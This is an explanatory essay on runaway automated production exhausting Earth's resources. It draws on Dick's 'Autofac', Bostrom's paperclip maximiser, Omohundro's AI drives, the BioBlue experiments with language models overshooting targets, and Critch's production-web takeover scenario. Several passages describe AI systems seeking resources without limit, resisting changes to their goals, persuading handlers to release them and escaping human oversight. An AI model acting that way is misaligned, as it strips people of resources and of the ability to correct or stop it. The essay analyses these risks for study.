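# Runaway automated production and the exhaustion of the Earth's resources

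## What is the scenario, and where does it come from?

Runaway automated production is a hypothetical threat in which machines take over mining, manufacturing and factory construction, then keep expanding with no set stopping point. Much of what they make is used to build more machines. The growth ends only when something physical runs out, whether a metal, energy, land or the planet's capacity to shed heat. Nobody has to intend harm, and the machines may be doing exactly the work their builders assigned.

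The scenario requires three conditions. First, production must have no stopping point. This could happen because the machines follow an unbounded objective, one where more output is always better (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example is an AI that runs a paperclip factory), or because they sell into a market whose demand is never satisfied. Second, the machines must be able to build more machines, since otherwise output can grow only as fast as people supply new equipment. Third, the accessible material must be finite, which it is on one planet, although "accessible" is hard to define. If any of these conditions fails, the danger is different. Factories that copy themselves but halt at a set number are just a quick way to build factories. A factory that has an endless goal but cannot copy itself wastes material at a steady rate, which leaves people years to deal with it.

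Scarce resources would probably not prevent runaway automated production from growing fast at first, because a year of mining at today's rate takes only a small part of what is in the ground. If production kept doubling, it would still reach the limits soon afterwards. Discussions of the idea tend to blur these two claims, which can both be true.

### Philip K. Dick's "Autofac"

The scenario appeared early in fiction. SF Encyclopedia's *Automation* entry traces the idea of self-sustaining, evolving mechanical life back to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). It also describes how utopian hopes for automation gave way to fears, including the fear that machines might destroy the world by using up its resources. Philip K. Dick combined these ideas in his story "Autofac", which the magazine *Galaxy* published in November 1955. The text is on Fandom's *Autofac* page.

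Early in a world war, the Institute of Applied Cybernetics starts up a planetwide network of automatic factories, mostly underground, to keep the population supplied. The Institute gives the network priority over people for raw materials. Five years later the war is over, but it has wiped out the knowledge of how to instruct the factories. Driverless trucks still deliver food, clothing, razor blades and occasionally microscopes to the settlements. Each factory keeps to its own territory, but nothing limits the network as a whole. It has already used up half a dozen basic minerals, and its search teams constantly look for scraps.

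Three survivors, O'Neill, Morrison and Ferine, try to communicate with the factory. They smash a delivery in front of the truck, and the truck tips out an identical load. They put the cartons back on board, and it dumps them again. They then drink some of the milk, spit it out with exaggerated disgust, and receive a form listing possible defects. O'Neill expects the factory to test the milk itself and ignore any defect they tick, so he has Morrison write in the blank space that the milk is "thoroughly pizzled", a nonsense phrase. He hopes that a complaint the factory cannot understand might jam it. The factory instead sends a representative, a machine with a recorded human voice, and O'Neill tells it that "pizzled" describes a product made when nobody needs it.

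The machine replies that its analysis shows a need for milk in the area, that no other source exists, and that its original instructions list milk as essential to the human diet. When O'Neill asks outright for a shutdown, he learns that the "inoperative cycle" is "not geared to begin until network production merely duplicates outside production". Sampling has found no outside production, so the factories keep running.

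The designers did include a stopping rule that made sense in wartime. The network feeds people until their own farms and workshops can do it. But people can't start producing without machines and raw materials, and the network holds both. It controls all the equipment for making synthetic milk, for example, and there are no cows. Each year it also removes more of the ore that a human industry would need, so the condition for stopping gets harder to meet. Refusing the goods doesn't help, because the network stops only when people produce their own, even if they already have enough.

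Morrison loses his temper and destroys the representative with a steel pipe. A repair team removes the pieces, and a duplicate comes in and announces that raw material intake is dangerously low. This gives O'Neill a plan. The Detroit and Pittsburgh factories are both short of tungsten, and their search areas overlap, so the settlements strip the metal from cutting tools, electrical switches and surgical equipment and pile it in the overlap as bait. Pittsburgh's ore carts get there first. A Detroit machine rams the leading cart, and both factories send reinforcements. Within hours they are arming and recruiting allies, and all deliveries to people have stopped.

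Thirteen months later, the settlements have sunk into what Dick calls semibarbarism, with handmade tools and horse-drawn carts. A flying bomb from San Francisco follows an ore cart through the doors of the Kansas City factory and guts it. O'Neill climbs down into the wreck hoping to salvage machinery and finds the lowest level still running, making small pellets and firing them into the sky from a hidden valve. He picks up one that has split open and sees machinery smaller than ants building a miniature replica of the factory. Morrison says the pellets are probably landing all over the Earth, and O'Neill wonders whether some can leave the planet.

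For most of the story, the network extends its mines and tunnels but matches its deliveries to an estimate of need, and the ore runs down because a wartime programme never ended. The network copies itself only late in the story, when the seeds introduce compounding growth. Dick seems to have cared more about the seeds. In a 1976 note reproduced on the website Philip K. Dick Fans, he explained that he had been thinking of fully automated factories acquiring the survival instinct of living things. He also credited another reading to the writer Thomas Disch, who had called the story one of the earliest ecological warnings in science fiction.

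### Von Neumann's logic and Moore's artificial plants

The theory of machines that copy themselves is slightly older than Dick's story. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out the basic architecture by 1948, as Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin recount in *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of their history of self-reproducing machines. His puzzle was that a machine that copies itself seems to need a complete plan of itself, and that plan would have to contain a plan of the plan, and so on without end.

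Von Neumann solved the problem of self-replication by using a single instruction tape in two ways. His machine has a builder, which can construct whatever a tape describes, a copier, which duplicates tapes, and a controller, which runs the other two. If the tape describes the machine itself, the builder follows it to assemble a new builder, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the duplicate goes into the new machine, which can now do the same. Because the builder will follow any tape, the machine can also make other things, which makes the idea interesting for industry.

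Von Neumann's theory did not cover fuel or energy, and the machine could not repair itself. He also assumed a supply of ready-made parts, imagining the machine in a well-stocked room where it and its offspring could keep copying themselves until the parts ran out.

It is unclear whether Dick knew about this. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, think Dick had probably read von Neumann on the subject, since he had written about von Neumann's game theory. But they also report that only a few specialists knew the work until *Scientific American* ran an article about it in 1955, and Dick had finished "Autofac" by October 1954. The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse developed a similar idea independently. In a 1957 lecture he described a "germ-cell", the smallest workshop able to make every machine in it, from which engineers might one day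 grow whole factories. *From Idea to Reality* cites his notebooks to show that he had been thinking along these lines since 1941.

The American mathematician Edward F. Moore made the first practical proposal in *Artificial Living Plants* (1956). He doubted that anyone would build von Neumann's machine, because its only use was as a demonstration. He wanted one that would copy itself from materials in nature. It would sit on a seashore and take magnesium and chlorine from the water, silicon from the sand and nitrogen from the air. Using energy from sunlight, it would turn these into wires, gears, pipes and finally another machine. People would then harvest the machines for the materials they contained, such as magnesium, much as they harvest cotton.

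Moore reasoned that a good design would be small or at least very thin, because the energy needed to make a machine rises with its mass, roughly as the cube of its length, while the sunlight falling on it rises only as the square. He pointed out that algae on a pond can double in under a week, while a sequoia may take centuries. He guessed that designing the machine might take five or ten years and cost as little as $50 million to $75 million if the chemistry proved simple, or take decades and cost hundreds of millions if it did not.

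The plants were attractive because their numbers would compound. An ordinary factory turns out goods at a constant rate, whereas a population of plants that reproduced once a year would pass a billion in 30 years. Moore himself concluded that people could not let them multiply indefinitely, because "they would soon fill up the oceans and the continents". Without wheels or propellers to spread out, the plants would shade one another and choke. He advised against letting them mutate, at least at first, in case they developed undesirable characteristics. He expected ecologists to worry about competition with natural plants for sunlight, and he thought governments would need international controls to divide up the areas for production and harvest. He also warned against choosing gold as the crop, since the multiplying supply would soon make it nearly worthless.

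Most of that list holds up well, but all of the restraints come from outside the machine. Harvesters have to keep up with a population that doubles every year, and governments have to keep to their agreements. Dick's factories also have allotted territories, yet the network still strips the planet. The fall in the price of gold is an ordinary market limit, which would not restrain a machine that didn't need customers. Moore's plants would also face a different limit from Dick's, because they are built from seawater, sand and air and would run short of room and sunlight long before they ran short of magnesium.

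Later writers developed both the promise and the worry. A 1980 NASA study considered self-replicating factories on the Moon. The physicist Freeman Dyson, in a 1972 comment that Freitas and Merkle reprint, expected that people might strictly limit such machines on Earth for aesthetic or ecological reasons, and might prefer to have corals and oysters collect minerals from the sea.

### Doubling times, stocks and ore

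Moore judged designs by their doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to become twice as large. He thought his plants would be a great success with a doubling time of six months or a year, but a poor investment if they took as long to double as money at compound interest, which takes about 14 years at 5% a year. (Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives a fair estimate.) Doubling a quantity *n* times multiplies it by 2ⁿ, so ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, twenty by about a million and thirty by about a billion.

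The table follows a material whose use doubles from each period to the next, starting from one unit.

| Doublings so far | Use in this period | All earlier use | This period's share of the total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 53% |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 52% |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 51% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 50% |

When use starts at one unit and doubles each period, each period uses one unit more than all the earlier periods combined, so about half of everything ever used falls in the latest one. This makes exhaustion hard to see coming. Ten periods of doubling would exactly empty a deposit of 1,023 units. After six periods, 94% of it would still be in the ground, and warnings of a shortage would be easy to dismiss. After nine periods, about half would remain, and the tenth would use it all.

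One can apply this to tungsten, the metal that Dick's factories fight over, by comparing a stock, the amount that exists at a given moment, with a flow, the amount used per year. Saloum (2026), in *Tungsten*, a data sheet from the United States Geological Survey (USGS), puts world mine production in 2025 at about 85,000 metric tons and reserves at more than 4.7 million. At a steady rate, the reserves would last about 55 years. If mining started at 85,000 tons and doubled every year, they would run out during the sixth year. Reserves ten times as large would run out during the tenth. Dick gives no tonnages, but annual doubling would roughly account for the shortage after five years in his story.

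That calculation wrongly treats reserves as all the tungsten there is. USGS (2026) defines reserves as the part of a known deposit that miners could extract economically at the time of the estimate. It compares them to a working inventory, which companies build up only as far as business requires. Resources are a much larger category that includes every concentration, known or suspected, from which extraction is feasible now or might become so.

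Copper shows how much larger the supply of a metal can be than its reserves. In 1970 the world's copper reserves were about 280 million tons. Miners have since produced about 712 million tons, two and a half times as much, yet reserves in 2024 were 980 million tons because exploration, better technology and changing prices kept adding to them. *Copper*, a USGS data sheet (Flanagan, 2026), reports 1.5 billion tons in identified resources as of 2015 and an estimated 3.5 billion tons in undiscovered deposits.

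This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that predict when a metal will run out by dividing reserves by yearly use. It gives much less reason to think supply could keep up with repeated doubling. The copper mined since 1970 and the reserves that remain add up to about six times the 1970 reserves, or one doubling about every 21 years. A system that doubled its use of copper every year, starting from the present 23 million tons, would finish the reserves in its sixth year and the whole 5 billion tons of resources in its eighth. Automated prospecting might find ore faster than people have, but it would also have to double its finds every year. Recycling is limited too. The metal in old machines still exists, as O'Neill's heap of surgical tools demonstrates, but a growing system has most of its metal in machines that are still running, and scrapping those to build new ones adds nothing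 to the total.

Miners would face poorer rock long before they reached the last deposit. Ore grade is the share of the wanted metal in the rock they dig up. Even if the plant recovers all the metal, a ton of copper takes 100 tons of rock at a grade of 1% and 200 tons at 0.5%, with correspondingly more digging, crushing and waste. Grade already affects output in a small way. Flanagan lists lower grades at several American mines, along with shutdowns of ore-processing plants, among the reasons for a 5% fall in US copper mining in 2025. USGS puts rock that is too poor to count even as a resource in a separate class, "other occurrences". It says the boundary between this class and resources is uncertain because it depends on what miners might someday find worth extracting.

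## Why would a machine keep producing after the need is met?

The factories in "Autofac" had a rule for handing production back to people, though it never took effect. The best-known example of runaway production has no such rule. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose sole goal is "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible".

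### What the paperclip example assumes

Bostrom devotes only a few lines to paperclips. He first mentions them in a list of ways advanced AI might differ from people, to show that a very capable mind could have a completely arbitrary goal. Later he uses them to illustrate an accident in which a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the whole Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. He doesn't say what the mistake was. His version has no customer and no order for paperclips, so there is no demand that the machine could exceed.

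The goal in this example has no upper limit and nothing competes with it. It is also permanent, Bostrom explains, because an agent judges any proposed change to its goal by the goal it has now. Switching from paperclips to staples would mean fewer paperclips, so a machine built to make paperclips would reject the switch and resist anyone who tried to force it. Bostrom limits this argument to systems with an explicit goal structure and one clearly identified top goal. People, he notes, have competing drives and may have no top goal. He nevertheless recommended building superintelligence with an explicit top goal, because a friendly goal would last just as well as a bad one.

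He also assumes that the machine is a superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. He expects it to develop molecular manufacturing and self-reproducing space probes. He thinks the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival, and could kill, persuade or block anyone who interfered. Even one confined to an isolated computer, with only a text link to the outside, might talk its handlers into releasing it.

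Exhausting the Earth's ore would take much less than Bostrom assumes. Dick's network can't interpret the word "pizzled", yet it still strips the planet. A system would only have to run mines and factories competently and keep running because people could not, or did not, switch it off. Bostrom's extra assumptions mainly explain why nobody stops the machine. A machine with ordinary abilities might have the same endless goal, but its owners could shut it down if they wanted to.

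### "As many as possible" and "enough"

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If *n* is the number of paperclips made, the simplest version of Bostrom's goal is

U(n) = n.

This is an unbounded objective, since every extra paperclip adds one unit of utility however many already exist. A bounded objective with a quota of *Q* paperclips looks like this:

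U(n) = min(n, Q).

The expression means "whichever is smaller, *n* or *Q*". Utility rises by one unit with each paperclip until the machine has made *Q* of them, then stays flat.

Suppose a ton of iron ore yields 600,000 paperclips of about a gram each. Under U(n) = n, leaving that ton in the ground forgoes 600,000 units of utility, even after the machine has made a trillion paperclips. The machine therefore has reason to mine all ore except what would take more material and energy to extract than it would give back in paperclips. With a quota of one million paperclips, the machine needs less than two tons of ore, and more ore adds no utility.

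People often suggest diminishing returns as a middle course. The tenth paperclip might matter less than the first, and the billionth hardly at all. A logarithmic rule has this effect. The table compares all three rules, using a quota of one million and base-10 logarithms.

| Paperclips made | U = n | U = min(n, Q) | U = log n |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 thousand | 1 thousand | 1 thousand | 3 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 6 |
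| 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 million | 9 |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1 million | 12 |

The logarithm makes extra output less valuable, but the gain never reaches zero. A machine that has made a million paperclips gains 0.3 units from making another million, while one that has made a billion gains only about 0.0004 from the same addition. A system of self-replicating factories also grows by doubling, and each doubling adds the same 0.3 units, whether it takes output from one million to two million or from one billion to two billion. Diminishing returns therefore do little to restrain the exponential growth that causes the trouble.

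Diminishing returns make people stop because people also have to give something up to get more. Someone who enjoys each slice of cake less than the last eventually prefers to keep the money. The machine needs a similar tradeoff before it will stop. If each paperclip carries a penalty *c*, then log n − cn (using the natural logarithm) is highest at n = 1/c, and the machine should stop there. The stopping point depends on the penalty, so someone has to decide what to penalize and by how much.

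Discounting, which gives later output less weight than earlier output, has the same weakness. If the machine values each year's paperclips at 95% of the previous year's, one factory running forever is worth 20 times its first year's output. If the machine spends the first year building a second factory and then runs both, the total is worth 38 times one factory's yearly output. When factories can double in a year, building more of them yields more value unless the machine discounts by more than 50% a year. A discount that steep would favour making paperclips now over building factories, so growth would slow. But one more paperclip would still be worth something in any year, so the machine would never do better by stopping.

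A function can even have a ceiling and still be an unbounded objective in the sense used here. The formula U(n) = n/(n + Q) never exceeds 1, yet it rises with every paperclip. What matters is whether the machine can ever finish. (Even a flat quota is less safe than it looks if the machine can't be certain of its own count.)

### Why most large goals call for materials and energy

A paperclip machine needs metal for its product, but AI systems with other goals might also seek resources. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully, because they would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation, he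 named the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and said that having more of them helps with almost all goals.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess-playing robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors. The robot therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so. It also has a reason to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep them from rivals. It could even protect itself by spreading copies of itself over many places, so that losing any one of them matters less.

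Omohundro expects these systems to become very efficient, making "every joule of energy, every atom" count. If a machine had a quota, halving the steel in each paperclip would halve the ore it needed. Under U(n) = n, the same improvement would save no ore, because each ton would yield twice as many paperclips and the machine would lose twice as many by leaving a ton in the ground.

The chess example is less general than it looks, because "as many games as possible" is an unbounded objective. A robot built to win a single game might also seek more computing power, but only until victory was almost certain. Omohundro's argument gives a good reason to expect a machine with an enormous goal to seek enormous resources, but it does not show that most goals are enormous.

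Some philosophers dispute the general thesis, called instrumental convergence, that a wide range of ends have common means. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving the agent's own desires, but he did not find better than even odds that the agent would choose to acquire resources. Critics object that his models contain no action resembling gathering supplies for later use, which is what the thesis is about. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* also challenges arguments that rest on power being useful to agents with many different goals.

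This dispute matters a good deal for predictions about AI in general, but less for automated factories. People would give a factory the goal of producing physical goods rather than one picked at random, so it would need materials and energy from its first day. How much it used would depend mostly on whether its goal had an upper limit.

### Experiments with language models

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would take enough and no more in four simple text tasks. In each round, the model received the current state and the history of its moves and rewards, then replied with the number of units it would harvest or consume. Each model did ten runs of each task, and each run lasted 100 rounds.

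In the simplest task, each model had to keep one level near a target by eating potatoes. The level also drifted at random each round, falling by up to five units or rising by up to three. The model could raise the level but not lower it, so after an overshoot it could only wait. Each potato earned one point, but when the level was more than ten units from the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of the gap. Overeating therefore brought a small reward and risked a much larger penalty. Both models mostly did well, and none of their rare failures was a runaway.

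The results changed when the models had to maintain two levels, even though the levels were independent and each worked just as before. Both models sometimes pushed one level far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near the target of 100 for about 40 rounds, then kept adding to one until it finished 227 above the target. In another run, it began increasing the portion by five units nearly every time, from 15 to 325, and finished 10,978 above the target. Near the end, each portion earned the model about 300 points, while the excess subtracted more than 100,000.

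Another task used logarithmic rewards. The model divided ten units a round between two stocks, and each unit added to a stock earned less than the one before, so the best policy was to keep the stocks roughly equal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began sensibly, but from round 11 it put all ten units into the same stock every time. That stock finished at 1,076 and the other at 154. By then, a unit added to the smaller stock would have earned about seven times as much as one added to the larger. Over the run, the model earned about 254 points from harvesting, when an even split would have earned about 337. Performance improved when Pihlakas and Kuriakose added a sentence to the instructions saying balance was beneficial, but some runs still failed.

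In the remaining task, which is the closest to mining or fishing, the model harvested potatoes that regrew faster when it left more in the ground. GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum and then harvested too little. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much and slowed the regrowth, though it did not exhaust the stock.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose show that runaways happen but not how often, because they report no failure rates. They chose individual runs to illustrate kinds of failure, and they say that some runs went well to the end. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta say they avoided averages because failures begin in different rounds and affect different goals, so averaging the runs would hide them. That is a fair reason not to average, but they could still have counted the runs that failed. Both models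 were small ones from 2024, well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about what those systems would do.

It is also unclear whether the models were maximising anything. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the models learned in training to maximise by default and that they tend to copy their recent moves. The abstract of a later revision of *BioBlue* favours copying, but leaves open why the problem appears only when there are several goals. Copying fits the most dramatic run well, because the portions of 15, 20, 25 and 30 rise in steps of five, and a model trained to predict the next piece of text might just continue the pattern. A system like that could waste a great deal of ore if it controlled a mine, but the explanation gives no reason to think it would hide its plans or resist being switched off, as Bostrom's machine would.

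Long-running tasks can also go wrong without any overproduction. Pihlakas and colleagues point to Vending-Bench, a test by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson in which language models manage a simulated vending machine. Every model failed in some runs, for instance because it misread delivery schedules or forgot orders. A factory with these problems would be more likely to shut down than to exhaust the Earth's resources. Pihlakas and colleagues also cite a study more directly relevant to stopping, in which Seungpil Lee and colleagues found that language models playing slot machines went bankrupt substantially more often when they could choose their own target amounts and bet sizes.

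### Could the goal come from outside the machine?

Bostrom's machine has one explicit goal and pursues it to the limit. Present language models do not obviously have such a goal. They learn from large amounts of text and from further training on many kinds of tasks, and a model asked for paperclips will normally take that to mean a sensible number. On this view, the paperclip maker is a poor guide to the systems that companies build.

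Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give a general reason to think that training would not produce a perfect paperclip maximiser even if someone tried. They argue that under realistic conditions a trained model won't satisfy the objective it was trained on, although developers often assume it does. The model may be unable to represent the ideal behaviour exactly, its training data are limited, and the training process may not find the best solution available. They add that developers can't fully translate what they want into a formal objective.

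This is less comforting than it appears, because a quota is an objective too. If training can't reliably instil "make as many as possible", it may not reliably instil "stop at one million" either. Maier and colleagues also warn about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They argue that without a mathematical account of the gap between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions, nobody can tell a harmless gap from one that leads to this kind of failure under strong optimisation pressure.

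Another reply is that the system around a model can drive endless production even if the model has no endless goal of its own. Suppose a language model plans purchases for a paperclip plant and would stop buying steel if anyone told it to. Every morning, the plant's software prompts it for a plan to beat yesterday's output and scores its plans by the number of paperclips shipped. Every few months, the owners replace it with whichever model scores higher. The plant as a whole then behaves much as if it followed U(n) = n, even though the model has no such goal.

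This reply is plausible, but the models in *BioBlue* could see their rewards in every round and still made choices that lost points. Showing a model its score therefore does not guarantee that the model will pursue a high one. Repeated selection is probably a stronger force, because owners who keep only the models that raise output don't need any particular model to pursue a high score.

An endless goal that belongs to the owners would be easier to change than Bostrom's, which belongs to the machine. The owners can set a new target whenever they like, and a purchasing model without a goal of its own has no reason to resist. But they may have no reason to change the target while each extra box of paperclips still brings in money. An ordinary paperclip company eventually runs out of people willing to pay for another box.

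## Could automated companies grow without human customers?

Many companies, unlike the paperclip maker, never sell to the public. A mine sells ore to a steelworks, which sells steel to a maker of mining machines, which sells machines to the mine. If a group of automated companies traded only with one another, they would form a closed production loop, and their growth would not slow when the public had all the goods it wanted.

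### Steel and mining robots

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander described a simple loop of this kind in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business software, and each change increases profits. An automated investment fund then takes over the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials instead of into family cars. If this happened everywhere, the result would be what Alexander calls an "ascended economy", which could keep building mines, railways and factories without any human consumer at the end of the chain.

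His smallest example has two firms. One buys steel and makes mining robots, which it sells for money or for steel below a certain price. The other buys mining robots and makes steel, which it sells for money or for mining robots below a certain price. Alexander suggests that the two could keep trading with each other until they filled the universe with steel and robots, even if no one else wanted either.

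This loop grows only if each robot yields more steel than it contains. Suppose a robot contains one ton of steel and digs enough ore to make three tons before it wears out. The first robot leads to three robots, those lead to nine, and the tenth round produces 59,049. If each robot yielded only one ton, it would replace itself and the loop would stay the same size. With any less, the loop would shrink and die out. So the firms need a surplus as well as a trading partner, and they also need ore and energy from outside the loop.

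Alexander himself doubts that such a loop would form except by accident. The first companies had to sell to people because there were no other buyers. The next companies sold to those companies, and so on, so every firm should trace back to something a person wanted. Nobody wants a closed loop of steel and robots, so nobody should pay to create one. A rich person could, but Alexander sees no reason they would. (Someone who thought of machines as humanity's rightful successors might.) He also expects people to remain the ultimate shareholders, since human money must have founded the first company in any chain of ownership, though he adds a question mark to that.

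He offers two ways an accident might happen. Two pricing algorithms once raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million by reacting to each other. Nobody intended that loop, but it increased only the price, not the number of books printed. A production loop would need working mines and furnaces at every stage.

His other suggestion is gradual drift. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the people it serves, and each layer slightly misreads what the next one wants, the mine could end up doing something very different from what those people want. If each layer preserved 99% of the purpose it received, about 37% would survive a hundred layers. Real companies don't lose purpose at a fixed rate, and a firm whose customers dislike its product usually finds out. But drift is more plausible than a sudden accident because no single step has to look like a mistake.

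### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described more fully how a loop might close. He calls his loop the "production web" and presents it as a story, without estimating how likely it is.

The story begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. Managers soon find that it can do most of their job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Heavily automated companies can negotiate and complete deals faster, so they increasingly trade with one another. Some supply materials, real estate, construction or utilities. Others are manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything if they have a site, some 3D printers, electricity and the right materials. Together these companies can operate without input from companies outside the group. Within a few years, software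 and robots replace nearly all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

Oversight weakens for several reasons. Banks run by people are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave regulators without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. American competition policy is little help because it tends to judge companies by their effect on consumers, and these companies sell consumers many cheap goods. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the factories for basic needs, and the factories are well defended.

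Critch loosely describes the companies' objective as maximising production, although their goals come from opaque software trained on successful business practices. In the scenario, once the companies no longer need to keep people content, less of what they do benefits people. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until people can no longer survive. Critch asserts this last step without estimating how much land or oxygen the machines would use.

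Critch then changes the details to show that they matter little. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate too, and regulators demand detailed reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. Some countries relax the rules to attract the companies, and those countries' economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Reforming one company or one bank would likewise not stop the production web if competition rewarded another for taking its place.

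In the fastest version, automated organisations build "factory-factories". Each factory-factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its local resources run out. The total would grow sixfold each day, doubling about every nine hours, but Critch takes no position on how fast such a story could happen in reality. Three of these organisations divide the Earth into sectors and race to fortify them, and he notes the strong resemblance to Dick's "Autofac".

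Critch later retold the story with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, under harms for which no one in particular is responsible. Their version drops the switch to digital currencies. The companies now pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which they have learned by imitating human executives. People also face a harder choice at the end. Shutting the web down means decades of economic disruption and possibly famine, because by then it supplies nearly everything. The alternatives are a war with the companies or extinction.

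The production web partly answers Alexander's doubt. A closed loop can form without anyone wanting one, because each firm can have a good reason to choose a faster supplier, and the fastest suppliers are automated. But this doesn't explain how the loop could grow without human customers. A steelworks may prefer an automated mine, yet it still needs someone to buy the steel. Critch and Russell explain the growth by supposing that the companies have learned to pursue size and market share, an unbounded objective like the one Bostrom gave his paperclip machine. Software that had learned to seek only profit would have no reason to expand once new factories stopped paying for themselves.

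### Who owns the ore?

The economist Robert Murphy replied to Alexander within a month in *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), an article for the Foundation for Economic Education. He raises two objections, which he calls quibbles. The first is that a robot and a unit of steel could not reproduce each other forever without waste, because that would violate the laws of thermodynamics. The second is that if one robot always exchanged for one unit of steel, the business would earn a return of zero, which is hard to reconcile with positive interest rates. Both objections apply only to a loop that exactly replaces itself with no outside supply. A loop that turns one ton of steel into three earns a large return, and it breaks no physical law if it takes in ore and energy.

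Murphy's main objection is that Alexander assumes the iron ore belongs to nobody or to one of the two firms. If people own it, Murphy argues, robots can't make trillions of copies of themselves without human approval. He compares runaway robots to cattle overgrazing public land, which happens because nobody owns the grass. If people disliked seeing the solar system fill up with robots, governments could assign ownership of the different parts of space.

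He also argues that every price depends on what final customers will pay. Land that grows good grapes is expensive because people will pay for the wine, and the same is true of glass, bottling plants and labour. A firm will lose money and close if no final customer will pay for what it helps produce. The machines could therefore control only the resources they had earned by providing something useful to the original human owners.

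When Murphy linked to the article in a blog post, *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), a reader challenged him on this, asking what would happen if the robots ignored property rights. Murphy answered that someone might build a robot next year that kills everybody, but that would not be an ascended economy. The reader then asked what would stop very efficient robots from lawfully buying all the land and ore they needed. Murphy replied that robots belong to someone, so they could become independent only if an owner deliberately let them go. He did not think humanity needed to worry much about an owner who programmed robots to explore the solar system and stop taking orders.

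Murphy is right that ownership gives people a way to stop the loop, but they would also need a reason to use it. An automated group might sell people $100 billion of goods a year and spend $60 billion making them, leaving $40 billion to buy mines and land. Each person who sells to the group gets a good price and may reasonably think that one more mine makes little difference. The group would then own more of the Earth's ore each year without anyone breaking the law.

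Humans could also own the group throughout. Its shareholders might prefer growth to dividends because growth raises the value of their shares, and a shareholder who wants cash can sell to one who doesn't. Murphy's argument, which is strongest against a loop that forms without anyone's consent, is much weaker against one whose owners keep agreeing to expand it.

### Would production collapse when wages disappeared?

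Automation could also stop itself by making companies' customers poorer. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models competing firms that can replace workers with AI. Its central idea is that a firm keeps all the savings from dismissing a worker but bears only part of the cost when that worker stops spending.

Suppose there are ten equal firms, and one replaces a worker who earns $100 with a machine that costs $70, saving $30. The worker had been spending $50 of that wage on the ten firms' products, split equally among them. Each firm therefore loses $5 in sales, and the one that automated comes out $25 ahead. Every firm has the same incentive to automate, whatever the others do. But if all ten replace one worker each, each firm saves $30 and loses $50 in sales, leaving it $20 worse off. The firms would automate even if they foresaw this, and promises to hold back would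 not help, because each firm would gain by breaking them.

If automating a job saves a firm *s* and reduces spending by *ℓ*, and there are *N* firms, a firm gains from automating when *s* is greater than *ℓ/N*. The firms as a group gain only when *s* is greater than *ℓ*. More competition therefore makes the problem worse, and a monopolist would avoid it. Firms can stop short of full automation if some tasks are hard to automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a basic income would cushion the loss without changing the incentive to automate, while a tax on each automated task could remove it.

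Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe the extreme case as one of "boundless productivity and zero demand". In their basic model, however, each firm's output is fixed, and some spending from outside the sector remains even when every worker has gone. The firms make one decision about automation and never choose whether to build more factories. The model also assumes that owners spend nothing on the sector's goods, although over-automation persists without this assumption. The paper gives a good reason to think that foresight would not stop companies from replacing the workers who buy their goods. It doesn't show that the companies would keep growing afterwards, and falling sales would ordinarily discourage growth.

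Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, illustrates the slump with an island where 100 workers and ten owners live on fish and coconuts. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers have no income. The owners each want ten fish and ten coconuts a day, or 200 items in total. The machines could supply 10,000, but most sit idle because nobody will pay for the rest. Such a slump would strongly limit runaway production, since idle machines don't use up ore.

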